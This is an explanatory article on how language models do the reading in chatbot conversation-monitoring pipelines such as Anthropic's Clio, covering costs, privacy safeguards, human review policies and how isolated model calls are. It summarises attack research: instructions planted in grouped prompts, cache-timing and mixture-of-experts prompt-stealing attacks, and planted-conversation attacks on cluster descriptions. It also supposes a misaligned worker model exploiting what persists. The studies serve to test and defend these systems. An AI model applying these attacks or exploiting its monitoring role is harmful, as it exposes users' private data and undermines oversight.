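# Language models as the workers inside conversation-monitoring pipelines

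## What is a conversation-monitoring pipeline, and why do models do the work?

A conversation-monitoring pipeline is a sequence of automated steps that turns people's conversations with a chatbot into summaries, labels, clusters or alerts. Companies that offer chatbots to the public run these pipelines on the conversations they hold. Language models do much of the reading. They are the same kind of program as the chatbot, taking in text and producing text. A language model that carries out one step of a pipeline is called a worker model.

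The best documented pipeline is Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations"), which Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, made public in December 2024. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes its design and testing. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter account for general readers, describes how the company's staff use it.

### Catching misuse and measuring use

Developers monitor conversations to catch people who break the rules of the service and to find harms that their testers had not thought of. Checking each conversation by itself catches some rule-breakers, but other misuse shows up only across accounts. In late September 2024, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. The company removed the network because the pattern across accounts broke its rules, even though no single conversation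 did. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unforeseen harms, for example around the launch of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer and in the months before the 2024 US general election.

The other purpose is to learn what people do with the product. Anthropic ran Clio on one million randomly selected conversations from its free and Pro tiers. Web and mobile application development made up more than 10% of them, teaching and learning more than 7%, and business strategy and operations nearly 6%. Clio also found thousands of smaller groups, including dream interpretation and hints for crossword puzzles. Companies had published little of this kind before. One reason, Tamkin and colleagues note, is that competitors can learn from usage data who a firm's customers are. OpenAI now publishes its own usage measurements under the name Signals. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026)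 uses aggregated data from individual plans to track how often people use ChatGPT and how wide a range of tasks they use it for.

A pipeline's purpose affects which conversations it processes. Tamkin and colleagues left out all business customers for their study of usage. For safety investigations, Anthropic also runs Clio on part of the traffic from its API (the interface through which other software sends requests to Claude) and restricts the results to authorized staff. Both uses exclude organizations that have agreements under which Anthropic retains none of their data.

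### Why people cannot do the reading

The most obvious obstacle is volume. ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users at the end of August 2026 and 1.2 billion in September and October, according to a table in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Adam Fry, who heads consumer products at OpenAI, also gave the 1.2 billion figure in an interview on 2 November, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Google's Gemini app has a billion monthly users, and Meta reported more than a billion for its assistant in the autumn of 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes that these monthly counts are not directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly one.

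In mid-2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, they sent it more than 3 billion messages a day, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, which relays the broadcaster CNBC. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each message would get through 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI would need about a million reviewers to read them all.

Privacy is a separate obstacle to human review, and hiring more reviewers makes it worse. People tell chatbots about their health, their money and their employers' business, and each additional reviewer is another person who learns these things. The work also strains reviewers. Tamkin and colleagues note that it is repetitive and may expose them to distressing material.

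Worker models almost eliminate cost as an obstacle to reviewing conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a Clio run over 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. Using models also spares human reviewers the strain of reading the conversations. The gain in privacy is harder to judge. A model reads the conversations instead of an employee, but the user's privacy then depends on what the model writes down and who can see it.

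### From a conversation to a cluster name

A hypothetical user asks a chatbot to improve her application letter for a nursing job. The letter she pastes in contains her name and the hospital's. Some days later, the developer's pipeline includes her conversation in a sample.

The pipeline places the conversation in the input of a worker model, together with an instruction to state the topic and leave out private details. One run of a model on one input is a model call. The text that the model can take into account in that call is its context window, and anything outside the window might as well not exist for the purposes of that call. The model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training has set and that determine how the model turns input into output. A call uses the weights without changing them. If the same model handles another user's conversation a second later,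 it therefore starts from the same state as before, and nothing of the nurse's letter carries over unless the pipeline puts it into the new input. (Chatbots appear to remember the earlier part of a conversation because the software supplies the earlier messages again with each new one.)

The call produces a short summary, such as "the user asked for help revising a job application letter". Clio's term for this kind of attribute is "facet". Other facets are the language of the conversation and the number of turns. Ordinary software can count the turns without a model.

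Next, the pipeline has to find similar summaries. It converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers. With only two, the nurse's summary might become (0.9, 0.1), a summary about improving a CV (0.8, 0.2), and one about fixing a computer program (0.1, 0.9). The squared distance from the nurse's summary is 0.02 to the CV summary and 1.28 to the programming one. A computer can use these distances to tell that the two job-application summaries belong together, without reading the text again.

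Clio groups the embeddings by k-means clustering, a standard procedure from the 1950s. The operator chooses a number of clusters, \(k\), and the program places \(k\) centres among the points. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of the points assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. If \(x_i\) is the embedding of summary \(i\) and \(c_{a(i)}\) is the centre of the cluster to which it belongs, the procedure lowers the total

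\[
\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - c_{a(i)} \rVert^2
\]

at each step until it can lower it no further. The procedure has two well-known quirks. The result can depend on where the centres start, and every point ends up in some cluster, including points that fit nowhere well.

The nurse's summary sits in a cluster with those of many other applicants. In a further call, a model reads a selection of these summaries and gives the cluster a title, such as "Write and revise job application letters". An analyst at the company sees the title, a short description and the size of the cluster. She does not see the letter, and if too few accounts had contributed to the cluster, the pipeline would have discarded it before she saw it. According to Tamkin and colleagues, models write the summaries and titles, while the grouping in between is arithmetic on embeddings. Anthropic's announcement is less exact,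 describing these steps as "powered entirely by Claude".

### Four arrangements

Clio is an example of batch analysis, in which the developer runs the whole pipeline over a sample of past conversations and studies the result. This suits questions that nobody thought to ask in advance, but it happens too late to stop an answer from reaching a user. When Anthropic announced Clio, it did not use the output for automated enforcement. Its Trust and Safety team, which enforces the service's rules, could trace a suspicious cluster back to individual accounts and review them.

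Live classifiers run during the conversation. A classifier is a model that returns a label or a score, such as "likely fraud", instead of prose. Microsoft checks the responses of its assistant Copilot for safety risks before showing them to the user, and Anthropic has systems that detect and block prohibited activity. Speed matters, and so does the choice of categories, because a classifier detects only what its designers specified. Anthropic compared its existing classifiers with Clio's ratings of how concerning each cluster was, and found a correlation of 0.71. The classifiers sometimes missed prohibited content when the user asked for a translation. They also raised false alarms over job seekers' CVs, questions about network security, and combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons.

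A third possibility is to have the model that answered the user do the rating. In Anthropic's self-assessment, that model rates the conversation's safety right after responding.

The fourth arrangement is an investigator agent, a model that can search stored transcripts, read the results and decide what to look for next, over many steps. The model's earlier output partly determines its later input, whereas in the other arrangements the developer's software fixes what goes into each call.

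A developer can run several of these pipelines at once, as Anthropic does with its classifiers and Clio. In terms of access, they differ mainly in how many people's conversations a single worker can receive. A live classifier or a self-rating model processes one conversation. The model call that names a cluster receives condensed material from many conversations, and an investigator agent can retrieve as many of the stored conversations as its search tools allow.

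### Who still reads conversations by hand

People still read some conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported on 14 September 2026 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, and sometimes whole conversations, to improve the chatbot's answers. Cox drew on leaked internal documents and on prompts that his publication, 404 Media, had seen. OpenAI told him that it tries to remove personal information before contractors read the prompts, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

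According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a second-hand account of the same investigation, a contractor reads an excerpt, writes a summary of what the user was trying to do, and rates several versions of the chatbot's reply from one to seven. She also sees an overview of the user's past interactions with ChatGPT, which can include the user's location, but she does not see a username. In some of the conversations, users had asked ChatGPT to keep the exchange confidential.

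Writing that summary is close to the job Clio gives a worker model, so their costs can be roughly compared. One contractor reported earning more than $50 an hour, and Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio over 100,000 conversations costs about as much as one hour of that pay. This comparison makes the model look somewhat cheaper than it is, since the contractor also judges the replies and the estimate leaves out the staff who build and supervise Clio. Still, a gap this large explains why companies have people read only small selections of conversations. At the pace assumed above, a thousand contractors would get through about 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily messages in 2025.

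The companies' own policies allow human reading on several grounds, and the user's settings affect only some of them:

- OpenAI permits authorized staff and service providers to see user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. It logs all such access. IBTimes Australia reports that the setting for model improvement is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and that opting out does not protect earlier conversations.
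- Google has human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). It disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes her activity. A user who turns off the "Keep activity" setting stops future review for product improvement. Review for safety continues.
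- Microsoft subjects some Copilot conversations to human review for product improvement and safety, and offers no opt-out. It also has outside research organizations examine conversation logs, for example to study how people search for extremist content.
- Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review to improve its models, and IBTimes Australia adds that this applies to users who have opted in. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* promises to detach the user's identity first and to limit access to a small number of staff. If a safety classifier flags a conversation, the company may use it for enforcement and safety research whatever the user has chosen.

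Automated systems pick out conversations for people to examine, according to the comparison of the four companies in Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats*. Filters also process text before a reviewer sees it, and Anthropic says it builds some of these filters from its work on privacy-preserving analysis.

### Three questions about a worker model

The rules for human reviewers address separate risks. Removing usernames limits what a reviewer sees, a retention period limits how long the data is kept, and an access log helps expose reviewers who abuse their position. With a worker model, too, evidence that one of these risks is controlled does not show that the others are.

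The monitoring model can read what the pipeline places in its context window and anything it can fetch for itself. A call doesn't change the model's weights, so information persists only in the files, caches and notes that a run leaves behind, unless some of these later become training data. Users could exploit what the model reads or what persists by planting text in a conversation. The model itself could also exploit either one if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend.

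## How isolated is a model call that reads one conversation?

Software selects the conversations before any worker model runs. A Clio run usually starts from a random sample, and Tamkin and colleagues sampled in two ways. To measure general usage, they picked conversations at random, so long and short ones had the same chance of selection. To compare languages, they picked Claude's replies at random and kept the latest sampled reply from each conversation. This second method makes conversations with more replies more likely to be selected, and the worker model receives the transcript only up to the reply they kept.

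Software then converts each transcript to a standard format, with special handling for system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the chatbot), images and metadata. It is unclear from the description of this step how much of that material reaches the worker model.

### One transcript and one question

An analyst who wants only part of the sample can run a screener first. Each screener call receives one transcript and one question, and the model must answer "Yes" or "No". Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic asked whether the conversation related to US politics, voting, democratic participation or the election, "even if only loosely".

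The extractor then writes the facets. Its prompt starts with a fixed sentence, followed by the transcript and a question, such as what the user's overall request was. The instructions limit the answer to two sentences in English, without names, locations, phone numbers, email addresses or other proper nouns. The software also writes the start of the model's answer, which is called prefilling. For the request facet, the prefilled text introduces a privacy-preserving answer and continues "The user's overall request for the assistant is to". The model only has to complete the sentence, perhaps with "revise a job application letter" in the nurse's case.

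The same prompt tells the model to assume neither good nor bad faith and to be specific about harmful conversations. One of its sample answers concerns a user who asked how to make anthrax. The model therefore has to describe precisely what the user did without revealing who she is. These aims conflict when the request is unusual enough to identify her, because a summary without proper nouns can still describe a problem that only one person in a small profession has.

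The prompt includes the privacy instructions only when the answer is open-ended. It omits them when the extractor rates how concerning a conversation is on a scale from 1 to 5, because a single digit can't contain a name.

In the configuration that Anthropic published in December 2024, both steps ran on Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation. The temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, was 0.2, low enough that repeated runs on the same transcript give similar results. These details may no longer hold, because Anthropic has since released several generations of models, and a later help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, describes the safeguards without naming the models. Changing the model would not by itself change how isolated a call is, because the software around the model determines which text goes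 in.

### A hundred thousand calls

The cost estimate for Clio assumes an average conversation of 1,000 tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text, each about three-quarters of an English word) and an extractor prompt of 300. A run over 100,000 conversations then takes 100,000 extractor calls, each with about 1,300 input tokens and 100 output tokens, for a total of 130 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens. At Claude 3 Haiku's prices, the input costs $32.50 and the output $12.50, so this first stage accounts for $45 of the run's estimated $48.81 total.

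Each call reads one of the 100,000 conversations in the sample. The conversations total about 100 million tokens, so even a context window of one million tokens would hold only about 1% of the sample.

The estimate assumes one extraction per conversation. The extractor's prompt takes only one question, so an analyst who wants the request, the language and the level of concern needs three calls for each transcript, or 300,000 in all. A screener adds another call for each conversation it checks. These extra calls reread the same transcripts, and none receives text from more than one user.

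Claude 3 Haiku processed the sample in 100,000 separate calls. Each call read one conversation, wrote two sentences about it and ended, without access to any other call's conversation or output. It is therefore true but misleading to say that the model processed the entire sample.

### How OpenAI labelled a million messages

OpenAI's main usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), gave each call a different piece of text. It sampled about 1.1 million conversations and then one message from each. The sample excluded users who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations, and accounts that were banned or no longer active.

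A single message is often meaningless by itself. In the paper's example, a user writes "10 more" after asking for cultural activities to do with teenagers. The classifier therefore received the sampled message and the ten messages before it, each cut off at 5,000 characters. Each call could include at most 55,000 characters of conversation, or roughly 9,000 English words, and most would have included far less. The researchers shortened the messages because very long inputs can make classification less consistent. Most of the classifiers ran on a small model, gpt-5-mini. The one that judged interaction quality ran on the larger gpt-5 and also received the two messages that followed.

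The two companies also handle personal details at different points. Clio's extractor receives the nurse's name and is instructed to leave it out. OpenAI first removed personal information with an internal tool called Privacy Filter, then gave the classifier only the cleaned text. This is safer in one respect, because the classifier cannot repeat a name it never received. But Privacy Filter is built on a language model, so a model still read the original message. The protection also depends on how much the filter misses. Chatterji and colleagues report that its decisions show "substantial alignment with human judgment" but give no error rate.

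OpenAI's classifiers could also pass on very little information, because they had to choose from fixed lists. A choice among \(n\) options conveys at most \(\log_2 n\) bits, which is 1 bit for whether a message concerns paid work and about 8.4 bits for the most detailed list, which had 333 categories. By contrast, a Clio summary of 100 tokens is long enough to include a name, an employer and a diagnosis. The prompt for the work question in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) tells the model to answer only 1 or 0, but the model could still answer differently, so enforcing the rule requires software that rejects every other answer. Fixed lists, like live classifiers, also miss whatever nobody thought to list.

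No member of OpenAI's research team saw the messages, and the team's software did not display them. The researchers checked the classifiers against human judgement on WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users had agreed to share them. At Anthropic, a small number of authorized staff can open the private environment where Clio runs and look at individual records. According to the later help page, employees cannot access raw conversations when Clio is used for research or to measure usage. This is compatible with the staff access, which is for purposes such as enforcing Anthropic's rules and auditing its safety systems.

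However, isolated calls do not guarantee anonymous results. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI ran classifiers over the conversations of heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, then used an identifier for each user to link the results to survey answers. A person's records can reveal a good deal about her when combined, even if each one reveals little. In this study, as in Anthropic's safety runs, the database that stores the labels connects them to a person without involving the model that wrote them.

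### Why one call carries nothing to the next

Chatterji and colleagues describe a language model as a function that takes a string of words and returns a probability for every possible next word. Let \(x_i\) be the transcript in call \(i\), \(q\) the question with its instructions, and \(\theta\) the model's weights. The answer \(y_i\) is then a random draw from a distribution that depends on these three things:

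\[
y_i \sim f_\theta(q, x_i).
\]

No other user's transcript appears on the right-hand side, and \(\theta\) is the same in every call. The order of the calls therefore doesn't matter, and a pipeline can run thousands at once on different machines.

A call has a kind of working memory. For every token, the model computes intermediate results called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens in the same input. This lets it answer a question at the end of a prompt about a letter at the beginning. Once the answer is complete, the server can delete the keys and values.

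The equation holds if each input contains one transcript, if the server reuses nothing from earlier calls, and if simultaneous calls do not interfere with one another. Operators have reasons, mostly financial, to relax all three conditions.

### Several conversations in one prompt

Putting several transcripts into one prompt and asking for several answers is the simplest way to lose the isolation. The operator then pays for the instructions once instead of once per transcript, but the model receives all the transcripts together, and each answer can depend on any of them.

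Grouping conversations into one call would save Clio's extractor only a modest amount. Ten conversations take 13,000 input tokens in separate calls and would take about 10,300 in one call. Over 100,000 conversations, this would save $6.75, or 14% of the cost of the run. Grouping saves a larger share of the input when the texts are short. If each message had only 100 tokens and the instructions still had 300, grouping ten messages would cut the input by about two-thirds. The extractor that Anthropic published does not group conversations.

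Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, tested how much one text in a shared prompt can affect the answers to the others. They grouped mathematics and reading questions in fives and added an instruction to one question in each group. Some instructions told the model to attach a phrase to every answer, such as a referral to a website. Others told it to alter the answers, for example by squaring every number. The model followed the instruction in 92.5% of cases with GPT-4o and 69.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the instructions targeted the reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy on the mathematics questions fell from 92% to about 25%. Groups of ten gave almost the same results for these two models. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to handle each question independently reduced the attack's success rate to below 2%. The same request did little for small open models.

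These laboratory tests used exam questions and models from 2024. They show that a numbered list inside a prompt is a weak boundary between users, because the model processes the whole prompt as one text. They do not establish whether any company groups different users' conversations this way.

Accuracy is another reason analysts sometimes give a call more than one conversation. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) sorted conversations by the part of life they belonged to, and its classifier did substantially better when it had information about the user's other conversations. The researchers therefore had a model summarize everything a user had discussed, and supplied this summary with each conversation to be labeled. A request for a lesson plan, for instance, is easier to place if the summary describes a teacher. This arrangement keeps different users' conversations separate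 but no longer isolates one user's conversations from each other. The researchers ran the models in their own closed computing environment, so no outside company received the text.

Cost can also lead an operator to show the model less than a full conversation. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that shares its main title with OpenAI's paper, labels whole conversations from their first five exchanges to limit the expense. The operator can thus change how much a worker model sees from one run to the next, and a published prompt describes only the run it was written for.

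### Caches shared between customers

Many companies that sell access to models save computation by prompt caching. The server keeps each prompt's keys and values for a while. If a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, the server reuses them for the shared beginning and computes only the rest, so the answer starts sooner. If different customers share a cache, one customer can learn something about another's prompt from that difference in speed.

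In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial services for this leak in September and October 2024. In the main tests, one account, acting as the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt that shared the first 95% of those letters, and the researchers measured the time until the first token of the reply. They compared 250 such timings with 250 for entirely new prompts, and reported caching only if so large a difference had less than a one in 100 million chance of occurring without it. Eight of the services cached prompts, and seven of these shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. The seven included OpenAI, though only for an embedding model. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, caches were shared only within a customer's organization, as the companies' documentation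 said. At least five providers changed their practice after the researchers contacted them.

This leak existed in services that anyone could buy, so it is better established than the interference in grouped prompts. But it doesn't give the model any text from other conversations, because the server reuses stored results only for text that the new prompt also contains, and the model would have computed the same results anyway. Gu and colleagues did notice differences of about one part in 10,000 or less in embeddings when the cache was in use, and suggest that the server may store the numbers at lower precision. Rounding of this kind does not add anyone else's words to what the model reads.

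Only someone who times the replies can learn anything, and all they can test is whether somebody recently sent a prompt that starts with a text they already suspect. Gu and colleagues tried to recover unknown prompts token by token and failed. They could not reliably detect one additional matching token, and each guess was cached, which spoiled repeated measurements. They do not rule out that others will succeed, particularly where the attacker knows a template and only has to guess the personal details that fill it.

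This reassurance would not hold for a less common design, in which the system stores finished answers and returns them for later prompts with a similar meaning. A user could then receive an answer that a model wrote from somebody else's prompt. Gu and colleagues mention these systems but did not test them.

Isolation in 2026 is better for customers who deal with providers directly. *CacheProbe* (2026) found no cache sharing between accounts when it tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly, but found sharing when it reached them through OpenRouter, a company that forwards customers' requests to many providers. Every Groq response that reported using a cache showed a match with another account's prompt, as did 4.8% of the OpenAI requests, and the Fireworks timings gave strong evidence of sharing. *KeyPooling* (2026) examines how such an intermediary can undo a provider's precautions. If the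 intermediary sends many customers' requests under the same credentials, the provider treats them as one customer. This matters much more to a firm that rents models through an intermediary for its monitoring than to a developer that runs its own models on its own servers.

Measurements on laboratory servers suggest that providers that keep sharing caches would find it hard to hide the speed difference. In *Where the Savings Go* (2026), researchers replayed real traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud service as a background load and tried to detect another customer's cached prompt. With the server at three-quarters of its capacity, the attacker's advantage was between 0.66 and 0.98 over three runs, where 0 normally means guessing and 1 means certainty. The attacker in this research is an ordinary customer. *CachePrune* (2026), which proposes a defence, assumes that she can tell whether the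 server reused cached data but cannot read the cache itself.

In Clio's extractor prompt, the transcript comes right after the fixed opening sentence, so the prompts for two different conversations soon diverge and a cache could reuse little between users. A cache would mainly help when the pipeline runs several queries on one transcript, and the stored computation would then come from that same conversation.

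### Requests that share a server

Servers also process many separate prompts together, in a group called a batch, to use the hardware more efficiently. Unlike the grouped conversations that Yue and Yao tested, the prompts in a batch remain separate inputs. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* that in an ordinary model, the calculations for one prompt cannot affect those for another.

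The exception that they study is a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Under a scheme called expert-choice routing, each expert selects the tokens that suit it best from the entire batch, up to a fixed number

\[
K = \frac{B \times L \times \gamma}{N},
\]

where \(B\) is the number of prompts, \(L\) their length in tokens, \(N\) the number of experts, and \(\gamma\) the average number of experts per token. With eight prompts of 100 tokens, eight experts and \(\gamma = 1\), each expert accepts 100 of the 800 tokens. If another user's tokens score higher, they can take the last places, and the expert then skips one of the nurse's.

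An attacker can use this competition to test guesses about a victim's tokens. She fills an expert's list until one place remains, then arranges for the victim's next token to compete for it with a token of her own. If the two tokens differ, their scores determine which gets the place. If they are identical, their scores tie, and the order of the prompts in the batch determines the result. The attacker submits the batch twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the output for her own prompt changes in a particular way, she knows she guessed correctly and moves on to the next token. In the experiment, this method recovered 996 of 1,000 secret words completely.

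The conditions were very favourable to the attacker. Yona and colleagues used only the first two layers of Mixtral, an openly available model, and replaced its routing with the expert-choice scheme. They rounded some of its numbers to make ties more likely, and limited the secrets to common lower-case English words. The attacker had a full copy of the model, chose which prompts shared a batch and in what order, and could submit the victim's prompt as often as she liked. She needed about 100 queries for each token. The experiment did not involve a commercial service, and such a service does not have to give outsiders these powers.

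A worker model has even less evidence than the attacker about the other prompts in its batch. The attacker learns the secret by comparing many runs and analyzing the results on her own copy of the model, whereas an extractor call runs once and does not control which prompts share its batch. On a server with this kind of routing, a stranger's prompt might slightly change how the model processes one word of the nurse's letter, but nothing in the model's input would indicate which word was affected or what the stranger had written.

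## What does a model see when it labels conversations from many users?

The first language model in Clio to receive several users' data in one input is the one that names the clusters. Before that step, a public embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, converts each summary separately into 768 numbers, and k-means clusters the summaries using only arithmetic on those numbers.

### A hundred summaries in one call

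Anthropic ran this step on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model than the extractor. Each labelling call receives 50 summaries picked at random from inside the cluster and, as a contrast, the 50 summaries closest to the cluster's centre that k-means assigned to other clusters. For the nurse's cluster, the outside summaries might concern job interviews or reference letters, and the model has to find a name that fits the cluster but not them. The model must write a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. One sample name in the prompt is "Generate blog spam for gambling websites".

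At 100 tokens per summary, the model processes about 10,000 tokens in this call, several times as many as in an extractor call. But the summaries can come from up to 100 people, and each conversation gets only a sentence or two. The prompt has no field for account identifiers, so the model can link two summaries to the same person only through their content.

When a model names a cluster, it often sees only some of the summaries in it. The cost estimate for Clio assumes 100,000 conversations in 1,000 clusters, or 100 per cluster on average, so a sample of 50 covers half of an average cluster and a smaller share of a large one. The name still applies to every conversation in the cluster. Tamkin and colleagues checked by hand 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters. The names were accurate for 99% of the clusters built from ordinary conversations and 96% of those built from conversations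 that safety systems had flagged. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

The cost estimate doesn't quite match this design. A thousand calls that each read 100 summaries of 100 tokens use 10 million input tokens, but the published cost table lists 1.0 million. The table may contain an error, or its figure may be based on only ten summaries per call. With 10 million tokens, labelling would cost about $31 instead of $3.75, and the whole run would cost about $76 instead of $48.81, which is still less than a tenth of a cent per conversation.

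Anthropic does not publish the number of clusters it uses. Someone who knew that number could work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed because it was too small to form its own cluster.

### From a thousand clusters to ten

A thousand names are too many for an analyst to take in, so Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. If \(n_{\text{base}}\) is the number of clusters at the bottom, \(n_{\text{top}}\) the number wanted at the top and \(L\) the number of levels, each level is smaller than the one below it by the same factor:

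\[
\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}} = \left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}.
\]

With three levels, 1,000 clusters at the bottom and ten at the top, the factor between levels is \((10/1000)^{1/2} = 1/10\), so the middle level has 100 clusters.

To build a level, Clio embeds the names and descriptions of the existing clusters and uses k-means to sort them into neighbourhoods of about 40. One model call reads the descriptions in a neighbourhood and some of the nearest ones outside it, then proposes broader categories. Another call reads the proposals from all the neighbourhoods and merges those that overlap. A separate call for each cluster then picks the best-fitting category. Clio shuffles the list each time so that its order doesn't bias the choice. Finally, a model reads the names of the clusters assigned to each category and renames the category.

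The call that merges the proposals is the first whose input derives from the entire sample. In the example, its input would be about a hundred names, roughly 1,000 words in total, representing 100,000 conversations. The table uses the assumptions of the cost estimate to show how quickly detail disappears as the calls cover more conversations.

| Model call | What it receives | Conversations represented | Average text per conversation |
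|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | One full conversation | 1 | 1,000 tokens |
| Cluster labelling | 100 short summaries | 100 | 100 tokens |
| Proposing broader categories | About 40 cluster descriptions | About 4,000 | About half a token |
| Choosing a top-level category | The list of ten top-level names and one cluster to place | 100,000 | About a thousandth of a token |

The nurse's letter becomes "revise a job application letter" in the labelling call. In the next call, her conversation is one of perhaps a hundred grouped under "Write and revise job application letters". At the top level, it might fall under a heading such as "Give career advice", which gives a model no information about her in particular.

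Clio groups clusters into neighbourhoods because the descriptions of all the clusters might not fit into the model's context window. A newer model with a window of one million tokens could fit 20,000 descriptions of 50 tokens each, so an operator could often show it all of them at once. The model would then see the whole sample in more detail than in the published design, without any change to the privacy rules.

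Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's grouping on 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages, whose topics they had specified in advance. Clio placed 94% under the correct one of 20 broad topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute part of this drop to the evasiveness of Claude, which both wrote the test conversations and sorted them.

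The prompts for the hierarchy also slightly favour categories that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This helps investigators, but it could make harmful uses more prominent in the list of categories than they are in the conversations.

### What keeps private details out of the labels

Clio's first safeguard is an instruction to the extractor to omit private details. The second is a minimum number of accounts and conversations per cluster. Without the account minimum, one talkative user could fill a cluster alone. Anthropic does not disclose either minimum. Its help page says only that each insight must represent "a meaningful diversity of users".

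This threshold limits what analysts see more than what the labelling model reads. A summary from a cluster too small to keep may still be among the 50 closest to a neighbouring cluster. Tamkin and colleagues do not say whether Clio excludes such summaries from the contrast set.

The paper describes a third safeguard, an instruction telling the labelling model to leave out private information. The labelling prompt in the paper's appendix doesn't include this instruction, but it has a slot for extra requirements that vary by facet. The example given, for the facet that records the user's request, is that names should be written in the imperative.

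The last safeguard is the privacy auditor, another call to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reads the name and description of one cluster, writes a justification and gives a score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the text could identify an individual or a very small group, and a score of 2 means it could identify a particular company, school or community. A score of 3, the lowest acceptable score, means the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. The auditor doesn't receive the summaries on which the description is based, so it can't check how many users a detail came from.

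The scale measures whether a text identifies someone, and a text can be very sensitive without doing so. In the auditor's instructions, a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts scores 5 because it could apply to many people. A request for help applying to a seafood restaurant in a named town in Maine scores 2.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the auditor on 1,237 descriptions. They took 607 acceptable ones from real clusters and made 630 unacceptable ones by inserting fictional private details into acceptable descriptions. The auditor classified 98% correctly and got about 25 wrong. The researchers do not say how many of these errors were private descriptions that it let through. If all of them were, it missed about 4% of the private ones. Inserted names and addresses are easier to recognize than a combination of ordinary facts that fits only one person.

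### What the privacy evaluation measured

The researchers then used the auditor to measure how much private information remained at three points in the pipeline. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the extractor's summaries scored 1 or 2. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the few others scored 4.

The 1.5% matters most for what the labelling model reads. If these summaries were spread evenly, the chance that a call with 100 summaries included at least one of them would be

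\[
1 - 0.985^{100} \approx 0.78.
\]

Summaries that could identify a person or a small organization are probably not spread evenly across calls, because people share personal details more often when they ask about CVs than about algebra. Some calls would therefore include several of these summaries and others none. Even so, a labelling model in a large run will regularly read one, although the description it writes may not mention the identifying details.

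Details that the scale does not treat as identifying are much more common. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, ran a rebuilt version of Clio on 100 synthetic medical conversations. With Claude 3 Haiku as the extractor, 49 summaries still contained the user's disease and 53 the user's gender. A labelling model would read these details, though in most cases they wouldn't be enough to identify the user.

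The clean result for cluster descriptions is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because there can't have been many descriptions to check. With 100 conversations per cluster, 5,000 conversations give only 50 clusters. Even if 6% of all descriptions contained private information, a set of 50 would be clean about one time in 20. The details of the experimental runs list 25,000 conversations for this test instead of 5,000, which would give about 250 clusters and, by the same reasoning, rule out failure rates above roughly 1%.

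The evaluation also used the same auditor that filters Clio's output. If the auditor can't detect some kind of private detail, that detail will pass through the filter and the evaluation won't count it.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups run their own studies through Clio, which it has renamed "Anthropic Insights," according to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) lists the groups as METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and laboratories at Stanford and Oxford. Anthropic had the shared data audited again and released aggregate results to the public. Annamalai and colleagues report that the outside testers could not reidentify any users and found no violation of the threat model, the set of attackers and abilities that Anthropic had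 assumed.

Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider an attacker who plants conversations in Claude and then looks for a particular person's secrets in the cluster descriptions. They argue that wider access and published results give outsiders a reason to do this. They built such an attack against their own copy of Clio. The audit therefore supports the narrower claim that people who only read the results could not identify anyone.

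### When a label quotes its sources

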